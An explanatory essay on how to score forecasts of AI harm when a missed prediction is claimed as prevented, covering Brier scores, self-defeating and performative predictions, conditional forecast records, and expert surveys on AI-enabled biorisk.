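# Scoring forecasts of AI harm when a miss is said to be a prevented outcome

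## When a predicted harm does not happen and is said to have been prevented

A forecast of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) gives the chance that a specified bad event involving AI systems will happen by a specified date. People publish such forecasts partly to inform others and partly to move them to act. If others act and the event does not happen, the forecast is hard to judge, because the forecaster may have been wrong about the danger or right about a danger that other people then removed. A prevention claim is the claim that a predicted harm did not occur because people responded to the danger. Such claims are older than AI, and climate scientists, epidemiologists and the engineers who worked on the year-2000 computer problem have had to argue over them.

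In a hypothetical case, a forecaster publishes a 70% probability that, within two years, criminals will use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack that cuts off electricity or banking for at least a million people. Over the following months, AI companies add safeguards. They train their models to refuse help with hacking, and they monitor customer accounts for misuse. Two years pass without such an attack. The forecaster says the safeguards worked. Her critics say the risk was always small and the companies wasted their money. Both sides agree on every observable fact but disagree about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the companies had done nothing, which nobody observed.

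Real forecasts resemble this one. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, discusses an October 2026 report by the news site Axios that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe. The companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack on financial services, internet access, power or water, and it was expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson doubts the forecast and places it in a thirty-year line of cyber-disaster scenarios. If no such catastrophe happens by the end of that period, which runs well into 2027, the same dispute is likely to follow. It will be harder to settle than the invented one because "expected" does not specify a probability.

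### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast does not become false when the event fails to happen, since it left a 30% chance of that. A scorer can still measure how far the stated probability was from the outcome. The usual measure comes from weather forecasting and was introduced in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Meteorologists had by then argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One of their worries was that a forecaster would adjust his forecasts to score better instead of reporting what he thought would happen.

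The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster in the invented case scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49. If the attack had happened, she would have scored (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* recommends the simpler scale from 0 to 1 for yes-or-no questions, which is used here.

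| Stated probability | Score if the harm occurs | Score if it does not | Average score if such harms occur 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

After two years without the predicted harm, a critic who said 10% has a far better score than the forecaster, and so does someone who answers 50% to every question. The last column gives the reason for using the rule anyway. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her forecast does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so she expects the best score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The property depends on the assumption that stating p does not change q. That assumption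 is safe for weather forecasts but may not be for forecasts of AI harm, because AI companies may respond to them.

A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster. Better evidence comes from her track record, meaning her scored past forecasts, and her calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities she stated matched how often the events occurred. Brier's paper gives an early example with 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, but only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but were overconfident when they considered rain likely.

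Weather forecasters also have a base rate to compare themselves with. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so forecasting 30% every time would have averaged 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts did better, averaging just under 0.10. No comparable base rate exists for a kind of attack that has never happened.

Suppose the AI forecaster has made ten separate forecasts of harm, each at 70%. If seven of the harms occur, she is well calibrated and her average score is 0.21. If only four occur, her average score is 0.33 and she looks overconfident. But if people prevented three of the six harms that did not occur, she had judged the dangers correctly, even though her record is identical to that of a forecaster who exaggerated them.

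### What a prevention claim contains

"It didn't happen because we acted" sounds like one statement. When a forecaster offers it in defense of a forecast, it usually contains four:

1. Without a response, the harm was likely.
2. People made a response, meaning actions such as laws, safeguards, patches or delays that might reduce the harm.
3. The response stopped the harm.
4. The forecast prompted the response.

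The existence of a response is normally the easiest of these to establish, but it does not prove the rest. In the invented case, the companies announced their safeguards, so nobody disputes that they existed, but they may not have stopped any attacks. Criminals may have found ordinary fraud more profitable, or the safeguards may have been easy to get around. Even if the probability of an attack without a response really was 70%, there was still a 30% chance that the two years would pass without one.

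To judge whether a forecast was accurate, we need to know if the danger was real, if anyone responded to it and if the response worked. The forecast's influence on that response matters only for deciding how much credit the forecaster deserves. Suppose the companies had never heard of the forecaster and added the safeguards because their insurers demanded them. If the safeguards stopped an attack, her estimate of the danger was just as good as if the companies had acted on it, but she deserves no credit for the outcome. Or suppose the companies spent heavily on safeguards because of her forecast, when no criminal group had the means to attack. Her forecast was then wrong, even though it was influential. People often confuse accuracy with credit in public arguments, since someone who wants to be called right usually wants to be thanked as well.

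### Predictions and warnings

A successful response can excuse a forecast only if the forecast was about a world without that response, so the difference between a prediction and a warning matters. A prediction is an unconditional forecast of what will happen given everything that affects the outcome, including whatever people are likely to do about the danger. A warning is about what will happen unless people act. The probability in a warning is a no-response forecast, which is a conditional forecast (one that applies only if a stated condition holds). The condition is that nobody makes a new response.

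The forecaster's "70% within two years" could be a prediction or a warning. If it was a prediction, the safeguards don't excuse the miss, because she should have allowed for them. She misjudged how the companies would respond, even if she understood the criminals. If it was a warning about what would happen unless the companies acted, its condition never held, because they did act. The score of 0.49 is then for a claim she did not make.

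People whose job is to warn judge their success by more than accuracy. In *(Re)defining Warning*, Proctor (2023) reviewed how US intelligence agencies have used the word and found three recurring requirements: a warning must be communicated, arrive in time to act on, and persuade. He quotes John Bird, a former national intelligence officer for warning, who said that a warning that comes too late "is not warning, it is entertainment." Under the persuasion requirement, an analyst who correctly forecasts an attack but convinces nobody has failed to warn.

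Some statements of doom are plainly predictions. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau forecast a nuclear third world war in 1979 and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Morgenthau therefore could not later claim that the war had been prevented. Mueller thinks today's AI alarmists are more cagey, because they put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10% and can announce that they were 90 percent right if everyone is still here. His joke is partly fair, because when the event doesn't happen, a 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a 0% forecast scores 0, a difference too small to tell the two forecasters apart. But the 10% forecaster can't boast about that score, and she doesn't need to claim that the harm was prevented. A forecaster who said 70% does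 need that claim, because she would score 0.49.

Many speakers never settle whether they are predicting or warning. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, suggests that some may phrase a warning as a prediction in order to change behavior. A warning of "disaster, if no action is taken" has little force, because the audience knows that somebody will take action. A high probability of disaster, all things considered, is more alarming and more likely to change what people do. If the prediction works, it is self-defeating, meaning that its publication makes the predicted outcome less likely. Mostly, though, Schubert thinks that people slide between the two readings without noticing the difference. Lawson is less charitable about the AI companies, whose scenarios he sees as stories told to members of Congress to bring about policies that benefit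 the companies.

### Leaving the response out

Forecasts that slide in this way are too pessimistic when scored as predictions. Schubert regards this as one cause of sleepwalk bias, his name for the wider tendency to underestimate how far others will go to avoid a disaster. The other cause is that extending a trend is much easier than working out how people will react to it. His examples of the bias include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent revolution, and predictions of environmental collapse and exhausted resources.

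The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Readers who replied to Schubert named disasters that happened despite ample warning, including the First World War, which followed more than a month of open crisis. One reader pointed out that a real test would need a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which is hard to assemble. Another objected to the treatment of Thomas Malthus, a stock example of a failed prediction of doom, because Malthus forecast hunger only if population grew without limit. The evidence is also circular, because each of Schubert's examples is itself a claim of prevention. An averted disaster supports his thesis only if it would have happened without the effort to stop it.

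Schubert still expects sleepwalking when a catastrophe arrives too fast, is hard to see coming, or is visible but less pressing to voters than other things. He also expects it when the parties are in conflict or leave the work to one another, and when the problem turns out to be technically harder than it looked. He tentatively lists advanced AI among the dangers that are hard to see coming. A forecaster who accepts his general point would still have to ask how many of these conditions apply to her case before lowering her 70% forecast.

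The opposite error is the preparedness paradox, in which a response succeeds, little harm follows, and people conclude that the danger was never serious. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes a version of it in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025): "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." A critic of his work had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok replies that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, was one reason the disaster did not happen. Epidemiologists use a similar name, the prevention paradox, for a different idea. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* attributes it to Geoffrey Rose, who observed that a measure with large benefits for a population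 may offer little to each person who takes part.

*AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a cybersecurity director, applies the preparedness paradox to AI. It argues that if companies prevent the worst harms, the warnings may later look hysterical, but this will not prove that the dangers were imaginary. That is correct, but the absence of harm does not prove that the dangers were real either, because a false alarm would have the same result. The paradox explains why people might overlook prevention that has occurred, but citing it does not show that prevention occurred.

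Researchers disagree about how far the public undervalues prevention. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared US election returns with government spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Tabarrok cites it to support his view that politicians gain more from dealing with emergencies than from avoiding them. Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg reached a different conclusion after surveying 3,000 Americans in 2021, with a follow-up in 2023. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69% preferred prevention to relief, while 20% preferred relief, and that a majority wanted more spent on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. These results count against the idea that voters dislike prevention, but they do not settle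 whether voters can recognize a particular disaster that failed to happen, which is what the preparedness paradox concerns.

In sociology, Merton (1948) called the self-defeating forecast a "suicidal prophecy," which changes behavior so much that it does not come true. The term appears in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, an essay about the opposite case. Its example is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Merton remarks that predictions about people become part of the situation that people respond to, whereas predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. He did not pursue the suicidal prophecy in the essay and referred readers to a paper he published in 1936.

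Merton did notice that the bank's prophet would cite the failure as proof that he had been right from the start, even though the bank was solvent until the rumor spread. Someone who makes a suicidal prophecy has the reverse problem, because events count against them even though they may have been right when they spoke. But Merton's category is narrower than the prevention claim. The forecast of an AI cyberattack was self-defeating only if the companies acted because of it. If safeguards that their insurers demanded had stopped the attack instead, the forecast would have played no part in its own failure.

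## How publishing a warning changes the chance of the harm

If the AI companies act because of the forecast, the chance of an attack depends on the probability the forecaster publishes, so there is no longer one true probability for her to find. Researchers describe this dependence with a reaction function, f(p), which gives the chance of the harm after the forecaster publishes the probability p.

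Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an attack is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the probability a forecaster publishes. If she publishes 0%, which we can treat as the same as publishing nothing, the chance is 60%. That figure already includes the effect of whatever companies would do without her forecast. For every ten points she adds to the published probability, alarmed companies add safeguards that lower the actual chance by five points. If she correctly estimates the 60% and publishes it, the chance falls to 30%, so her forecast is twice the actual chance. If she publishes 30% instead, the companies do less and the chance is 45%. Only a forecast of 40% is still correct after people react to it, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecast like this is self-consistent, and mathematicians call the number a fixed point of f.

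### When a self-consistent forecast exists

A self-defeating forecast can still be accurate. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that some cannot be, because publishing each new estimate changes the chance of the harm again. One of its readers objected that a forecaster can usually publish an estimate that will be correct once people have reacted to it.

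Economists had the same argument decades ago. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani gave a mathematical answer in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts published the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones. Simon studied forecasts that draw voters toward the leading candidate or the underdog. All three proved that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within limits and people's reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

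Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain Simon's proof by drawing the curve of f in a square. The published probability runs along the bottom and the resulting chance runs up the side, so the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. A curve drawn this way without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, and the point where it touches is a self-consistent forecast. If a higher forecast always makes the harm less likely, the curve slopes downward and meets the diagonal only once.

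If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once it is published. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of authorities who impose social distancing only when the forecast chance of a Covid-19 surge is above 50%. In this simplified case, distancing always works and a surge is certain without it. A surge therefore never follows a forecast above 50% and always follows a forecast of 50% or below, so no published forecast can be correct. An AI regulator who suspended a model whenever an official forecast passed 50% could put forecasters in the same position. Boeken and his coauthors propose that forecasters instead publish conditional forecasts, one for each possible response.

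How often this happens is disputed. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. Institutions do use cutoffs, but a forecaster who doesn't know exactly where the cutoff is still faces a continuous f. If she thinks the regulator's cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, her estimate of the chance of harm falls in a straight line from 100% to 0% as her published forecast rises from 40% to 60%, and a forecast of 50% is self-consistent. The critics' objection is strongest when the cutoff is written down in advance.

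*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even then, a forecaster can be well calibrated by randomizing. In the Covid-19 case, she could toss a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The surge would come half the time, so anyone who treated the two numbers as practically equal would find her calibration excellent. But her forecasts would be useless, with an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as for answering 50% to everything. In Perdomo's own example, the chance of the event is always one percentage point away from the published forecast, higher if the forecast is 50% or less and lower if it is above 50%. The coin-tosser again scores about 0.25, while a forecaster who always said 0%, or always said 100%, would score 0.01.

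Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how much they will believe her. If the companies take the AI forecaster half as seriously as she expects, f(p) becomes 0.6 − 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast rises from 40% to 48%. If she still publishes 40%, the chance of an attack will be 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

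Forecasters who get many attempts can learn the reaction by trial and error. If the AI forecaster starts at 60% and always republishes the chance that her last forecast produced, she goes to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, approaching 40%. This works only when the reaction is mild. With f(p) = 0.8 − p, she would alternate between 60% and 20% forever. Perdomo proves that more sophisticated methods can learn calibrated forecasts even when the reaction jumps, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Traffic apps make forecasts often enough to use such methods. A forecaster of an unprecedented AI attack has to judge the reaction in advance, because she may get only one round and the safeguards that companies install after hearing 60% will not disappear when she revises her forecast to 30%.

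### Why the best score is somewhere else

Suppose she judges it perfectly. If all she wants is a good Brier score, she still won't publish 40%. Publishing p now sets the true probability q to f(p), so her expected score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p)

= p² + (0.6 − 0.5p)(1 − 2p)

= 2p² − 1.7p + 0.6.

The slope of this curve is 4p − 1.7, which is zero at p = 0.425. She therefore gets her best expected score by publishing 42.5%, even though the chance of an attack is then 38.75%.

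| Published probability | Resulting chance of an attack | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.340 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

Unlike a weather forecaster, someone who warns of an attack can change the q(1 − q) term in her expected Brier score, because her warning can change q, the chance of the attack. If she forecasts 40%, she scores 0.16 if there is no attack and 0.36, which is worse, if there is one. She therefore benefits if there is no attack, and she can make one less likely by publishing a slightly higher number. The Brier score squares the error, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compare such a forecaster to a trader who already owns many securities that pay out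 if a certain event happens. The trader will buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely.

In this example, overstating the danger by publishing 42.5% instead of 40% improves the expected score by only 0.00125, too little to detect in a track record. The gain can be larger for unlikely harms, which include many catastrophes. Suppose the chance of an attack starts at 15% and falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point in the published forecast, until it reaches zero. The self-consistent forecast is 10%, with an expected score of 0.09. Publishing 20% gives the best expected score, 0.07, even though it lowers the real chance to 5% and so overstates the danger fourfold.

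The incentive reverses when the self-consistent forecast is above 50%. If f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast is 60%, but a forecast of 57.5% has the best expected score. A forecaster who cared only about her score would publish 57.5%, which understates the danger and raises the chance of an attack from 60% to 61.25%.

### Whether a different rule or an audit would help

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still accurate after people react to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper rule (one under which only the true probability earns the best expected score) always gives the best expected score to a self-consistent forecast, even when exactly one exists. If reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring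 forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%.

They also limit how large the gap can be between the best-scoring forecast and the chance it produces. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap is at most the steepness of f multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the worked example that is 0.5 × 7.5, or 3.75 points, which equals the actual gap between 42.5% and 38.75%. With a steepness of 0.5, the gap can never exceed 25 points.

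For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the gap as small as they like with specially built rules, provided they know how steep the reaction could be. But these rules make the stakes extremely uneven, and the researchers prove that any rule with the same guarantee does too. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With more than two outcomes, such as no attack, a contained attack and a national blackout, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given steepness.

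They used simulations to gauge how large the errors can be under the Brier score. In 948 runs with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between the lists of probabilities. In the runs with two outcomes, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for every steepness up to 0.5. Those runs covered only forecasts that make an event more likely, such as predicting a bank run, so they are indirect evidence about warnings. The researchers also invented the reactions instead of estimating them from data, so the results show that large errors are possible, but not that real forecasters make them.

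Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that when forecasts have influence, a forecaster can do well either by learning what will happen or by steering events toward something easier to forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether audits could discourage steering. He models two kinds of reaction to a forecast. Under "drift", the chance of the event moves toward the published number, as when a forecast of inflation makes people buy early and pushes prices up. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast pulls the chance back toward 50%, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win. If that candidate starts with a 90% chance and the forecaster publishes 90%, the chance drops to about 64%. Under both reactions, every strictly proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to misreport any probability other than 0%, 50% or 100%.

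Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the probability before publication. By that standard, the honest forecast in the worked example is 60%, so his audits would not push the forecaster toward the self-consistent 40%. The audits penalize forecasters caught misreporting, and larger misreports are more likely to be caught. This reduces exaggeration but does not eliminate it. In one version of his drift model, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 80% when the penalty equals the worst possible Brier score, and 71% when the penalty is ten times as large.

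Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of paying her for her score. Her report can then change only the audit penalty, so she does best by reporting honestly. But the auditor has to know the true probability well enough to recognize a misreport, and Chan concedes that a wrong forecast can look as plausible as the right one. For an attack that has never happened, an auditor could do little more than compare the published number with what the forecaster told her colleagues in private.

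### What a forecaster can claim afterwards

An unconditional forecast has to allow for how people will respond, including to the forecast itself, so "my warning changed things" does not by itself excuse a miss. The forecaster who published 60% and saw no attack may be right that her warning halved the danger. But if 60% was her estimate of what would happen, all things considered, it was wrong, because the chance was 30% once she had published it. She could have published 40% instead. If she made a hundred forecasts of 60% like this one, about thirty of the attacks would happen, and she would rightly be judged overconfident.

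She has a better excuse if the companies followed a known cutoff that left her no correct number to publish. If they instead reacted far more strongly than she had reason to expect, her excuse is weaker, because misjudging the audience is an understandable mistake but still a forecasting error. If she meant 60% as the chance of harm assuming no one responded to her warning, her estimate was exactly right, but she needed to state that assumption.

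Forecasters who want people to act can reply that a self-consistent forecast, which already accounts for the response to it, may not prompt anyone to act. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes climate scientists who worry that forecasts allowing for society's response would reduce the concern that drives that response. Schubert makes the related point in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

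Taken literally, the reply does not fit the worked example. If a 40% forecast led nobody to act, the chance of an attack would stay at 60% and the forecast would not be self-consistent. It is self-consistent only because the companies respond to it by cutting the risk by twenty percentage points. If they ignored every forecast below 50%, their response would jump at that threshold, and no forecast would be self-consistent.

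The reply is more convincing when people react to the explanation as well as to the number. Companies that hear "40%, allowing for what you will do about it" may decide that the risk is already being handled and do less. The forecaster then needs to estimate how companies will react to that whole message, and the self-consistent number, the one that stays accurate after they react, will be higher.

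She also faces a trade-off between an accurate forecast and a lower risk of attack. Publishing 40% leaves a 40% chance of an attack, publishing 60% leaves 30%, and publishing 100% leaves 10%, at least until the companies notice the exaggeration and stop believing her. Whether she should accept a worse score to reduce the risk depends on what a warning is for. But if she publishes 60% for its effect on the companies, she can't also claim it is an accurate unconditional forecast.

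## What to write down when the forecast is made

A forecaster who wants to warn people and also be accurate can publish two probabilities, one for the harm if people respond to the danger and one if they don't. She has to write both down before anyone knows the outcome. A condition added later can excuse any miss, because after a warning somebody has nearly always done something about the danger. If a company has patched its software or a parliament has passed a law, she can say that her 70% forecast assumed nobody would act.

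Suppose a forecaster made 100 forecasts of harm at 70% each, and only 30 of the harms occurred. She was badly overconfident. But if she excuses 57 of her 70 misses by citing a response to the risk, 43 forecasts remain, of which 30 came true, and she looks almost perfectly calibrated. She has no reason to look for responses in the 30 cases where the harm occurred, although companies probably took precautions there too. A condition written in advance excludes hits as well as misses. If companies adopt the safeguards it names and the harm occurs anyway, she can't count that as a success for her forecast, which assumed no response.

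### A forecast for each response

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends a separate conditional forecast for each of several responses, because people can act on such forecasts without making them wrong. The post also suggests that unstated conditions explain part of the wide disagreement about AI risk. For example, two researchers might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% without strict regulation and 5% with it. One thinks regulation is 90% likely and publishes an overall risk of 7.5%. The other thinks it is 10% likely and publishes 27.5%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how likely regulation is. Publishing the conditional numbers would make this clear, and would also show a government that regulation might reduce the risk by 25 percentage points. It is unknown how much of the real disagreement about AI risk has this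 cause.

A conditional forecast is unaffected by its own publication only if the condition describes the response precisely. "Companies add safeguards" could mean that they add a warning message or a large new security department. If an alarming forecast leads companies to add the department instead of the message, the chance of harm changes even though both responses meet the condition.

### The fields of a record

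The table fills in a record for the invented forecast of an AI cyberattack. All the entries, including the probabilities, are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the record | January 1, 2027 |
| Harm | Criminals use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack that cuts off electricity or banking |
| Threshold | At least one million people in one country, for at least 24 hours |
| Period | July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2029 |
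| Response | By June 30, 2027, at least four of five named AI companies publish an outside auditor's report confirming that they check customer accounts for hacking and suspend offenders |
| Probability of the response | 80% |
| Probability of harm with the response | 25% |
| Probability of harm without it | 70% |
| Probability of harm overall | 34% |
| Early signs by June 30, 2028, even if the response works | Agencies in at least two countries report a failed AI-assisted attack on a power company or bank (60%); police somewhere charge a criminal group with preparing one (50%) |
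| Judge | Three named people, two of them chosen by the forecaster's critics, who decide by December 31, 2029 from government reports and court documents |

The forecast needs a threshold for the harm and a deadline because people will argue about near misses. Without the threshold, a two-hour failure of one bank's website might count. The deadline stops the forecaster from saying that the attack is still coming.

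The forecast should define the response so that someone who knows nothing about the dispute can tell whether it happened, for example as four published audit reports rather than as "companies take the threat seriously." The response also needs its own deadline, before the period for the harm begins. Otherwise an attack could come first and prompt the companies to act, and the record would show a response followed by no further attack. This record doesn't cover an attack before July 2027, so the forecaster would need a separate forecast for that.

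The two probabilities of harm need a note on what "with the response" means. It could mean the chance of an attack given that the companies act, whatever their reason. Companies may be more likely to act when they have seen signs of a coming attack, so the 25% would have to be higher to reflect that evidence. The forecaster could instead mean the chance of an attack if something unrelated, such as an insurer's demand, made the companies act. Only under this second meaning is the gap between 25% and 70% her estimate of how much the safeguards lower the chance of an attack.

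Early signs are events that the forecaster expects if the danger is real, whether or not the response stops the harm. They are useful only where her critics expect something different. For example, she might give a 60% chance to a failed criminal attack on a city's power supply by mid-2028, while a critic who thinks that criminals will stick to ordinary fraud gives it 10%. Both can then learn something by that date, even if no city ever loses power.

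The judge's field should name the evidence as well as the people, because the evidence may not be public. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a forecast by the AI company Anthropic that lacked some of these fields. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match human experts at almost any mental task.) The post warns that outsiders might have to wait to learn whether the forecast was right if companies delay releasing their most powerful systems. It also asks what probability Anthropic had in mind, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% but some of the company's statements sounded less confident.

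The forecaster should keep the finished record somewhere she cannot edit it, such as a public ledger of AI forecasts. If she changes her mind, she adds a new dated record and leaves the old one in place.

### Checking that the numbers agree

The four probabilities in the record are not independent of one another. They have to satisfy

P(harm) = P(harm if response) × P(response) + P(harm if none) × P(no response)

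= 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20

= 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34.

The forecaster can consistently warn of a 70% risk without the response and predict a 34% risk overall. If she told a newspaper that the risk was 70% "all things considered", while still thinking that the response was 80% likely and that the risk without it was 70%, she would have to believe that the risk was also 70% with the response, which means the safeguards would not reduce it.

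The check can also expose a hidden assumption. Suppose she gives 25% with the response, 70% without it and 60% overall, but does not say how likely the response is. Her numbers imply a probability of (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or about 22%. If she has said elsewhere that companies are sure to act, one of her numbers is wrong. Numbers that pass the check are consistent, but they could all still be mistaken.

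Publishing the forecast can change how likely companies are to act, so the 80% has to be her estimate of the chance that they will act once the record is public. If she thinks they would be only 50% likely to act without her warning, the chance of an attack would be 47.5% if she kept quiet and 34% if she publishes. She therefore has to guess only how publication changes one well-defined decision, rather than how the companies' reaction changes the danger as a whole.

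The formula also requires the two cases to cover everything that could happen. If three of the five companies publish audits, that counts as no response in the record, so her 70% has to allow for partial responses like this. To forecast what would happen if every company did nothing, she needs a third case with its own probability, which adds a third term to the sum.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

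The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has collected real forecasts in much this form. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to study whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, might help people make biological weapons. The harm was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The table gives the median expert's forecast, meaning that half the experts gave a higher number and half a lower one.

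| Condition | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards and screening | 0.4% |

The last two rows give a forecast without a response and a forecast with one. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo describes a response with two parts. In the first, AI companies keep their most advanced models private and block "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give forbidden help. In the second, major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. An outsider could check whether the screening laws exist, but might have to argue about which economies are major and how well the blocks must work.

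The memo gives no probability that companies and governments will do all this, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts' overall forecast of epidemic risk, in a world where AI has this capability, was near 0.4% or near 1.25%. If the probability were 50%, the overall risk would be 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.25%, or about 0.8%.

One part of the study could be scored almost at once. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that AI had already matched them by April 2025. Those participants were wrong about the pace of AI by more than five years, which counts as a miss whether or not an epidemic ever happens.

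An expert who put the baseline risk at 0.3% and the risk given the capability at 1.5% was consistent only if they thought the capability was at most 20% likely, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI had the capability, that expert should have raised their forecast to about 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had passed the virology test months earlier. This was a different panel, so no one had necessarily contradicted themselves, and its definition of the harm was slightly wider, including $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths. Still, the lower forecast is a reason to doubt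 that 1.5% was a settled expert view of what the test result would mean.

The later study also has a good example of an early sign. The nonprofit Active Site was running a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with LLMs. It removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models, so the trial could detect a danger that safeguards might otherwise hide. Before seeing the results, the forecasters estimated what share of novices would complete all three main tasks. Their median forecast was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

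After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also saw one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole change. Parry and colleagues then asked them to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. These forecasters have said in advance what result would raise their estimates and by how much, which makes it harder for them to explain away a bad result later.

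### Recording and grading AI 2027

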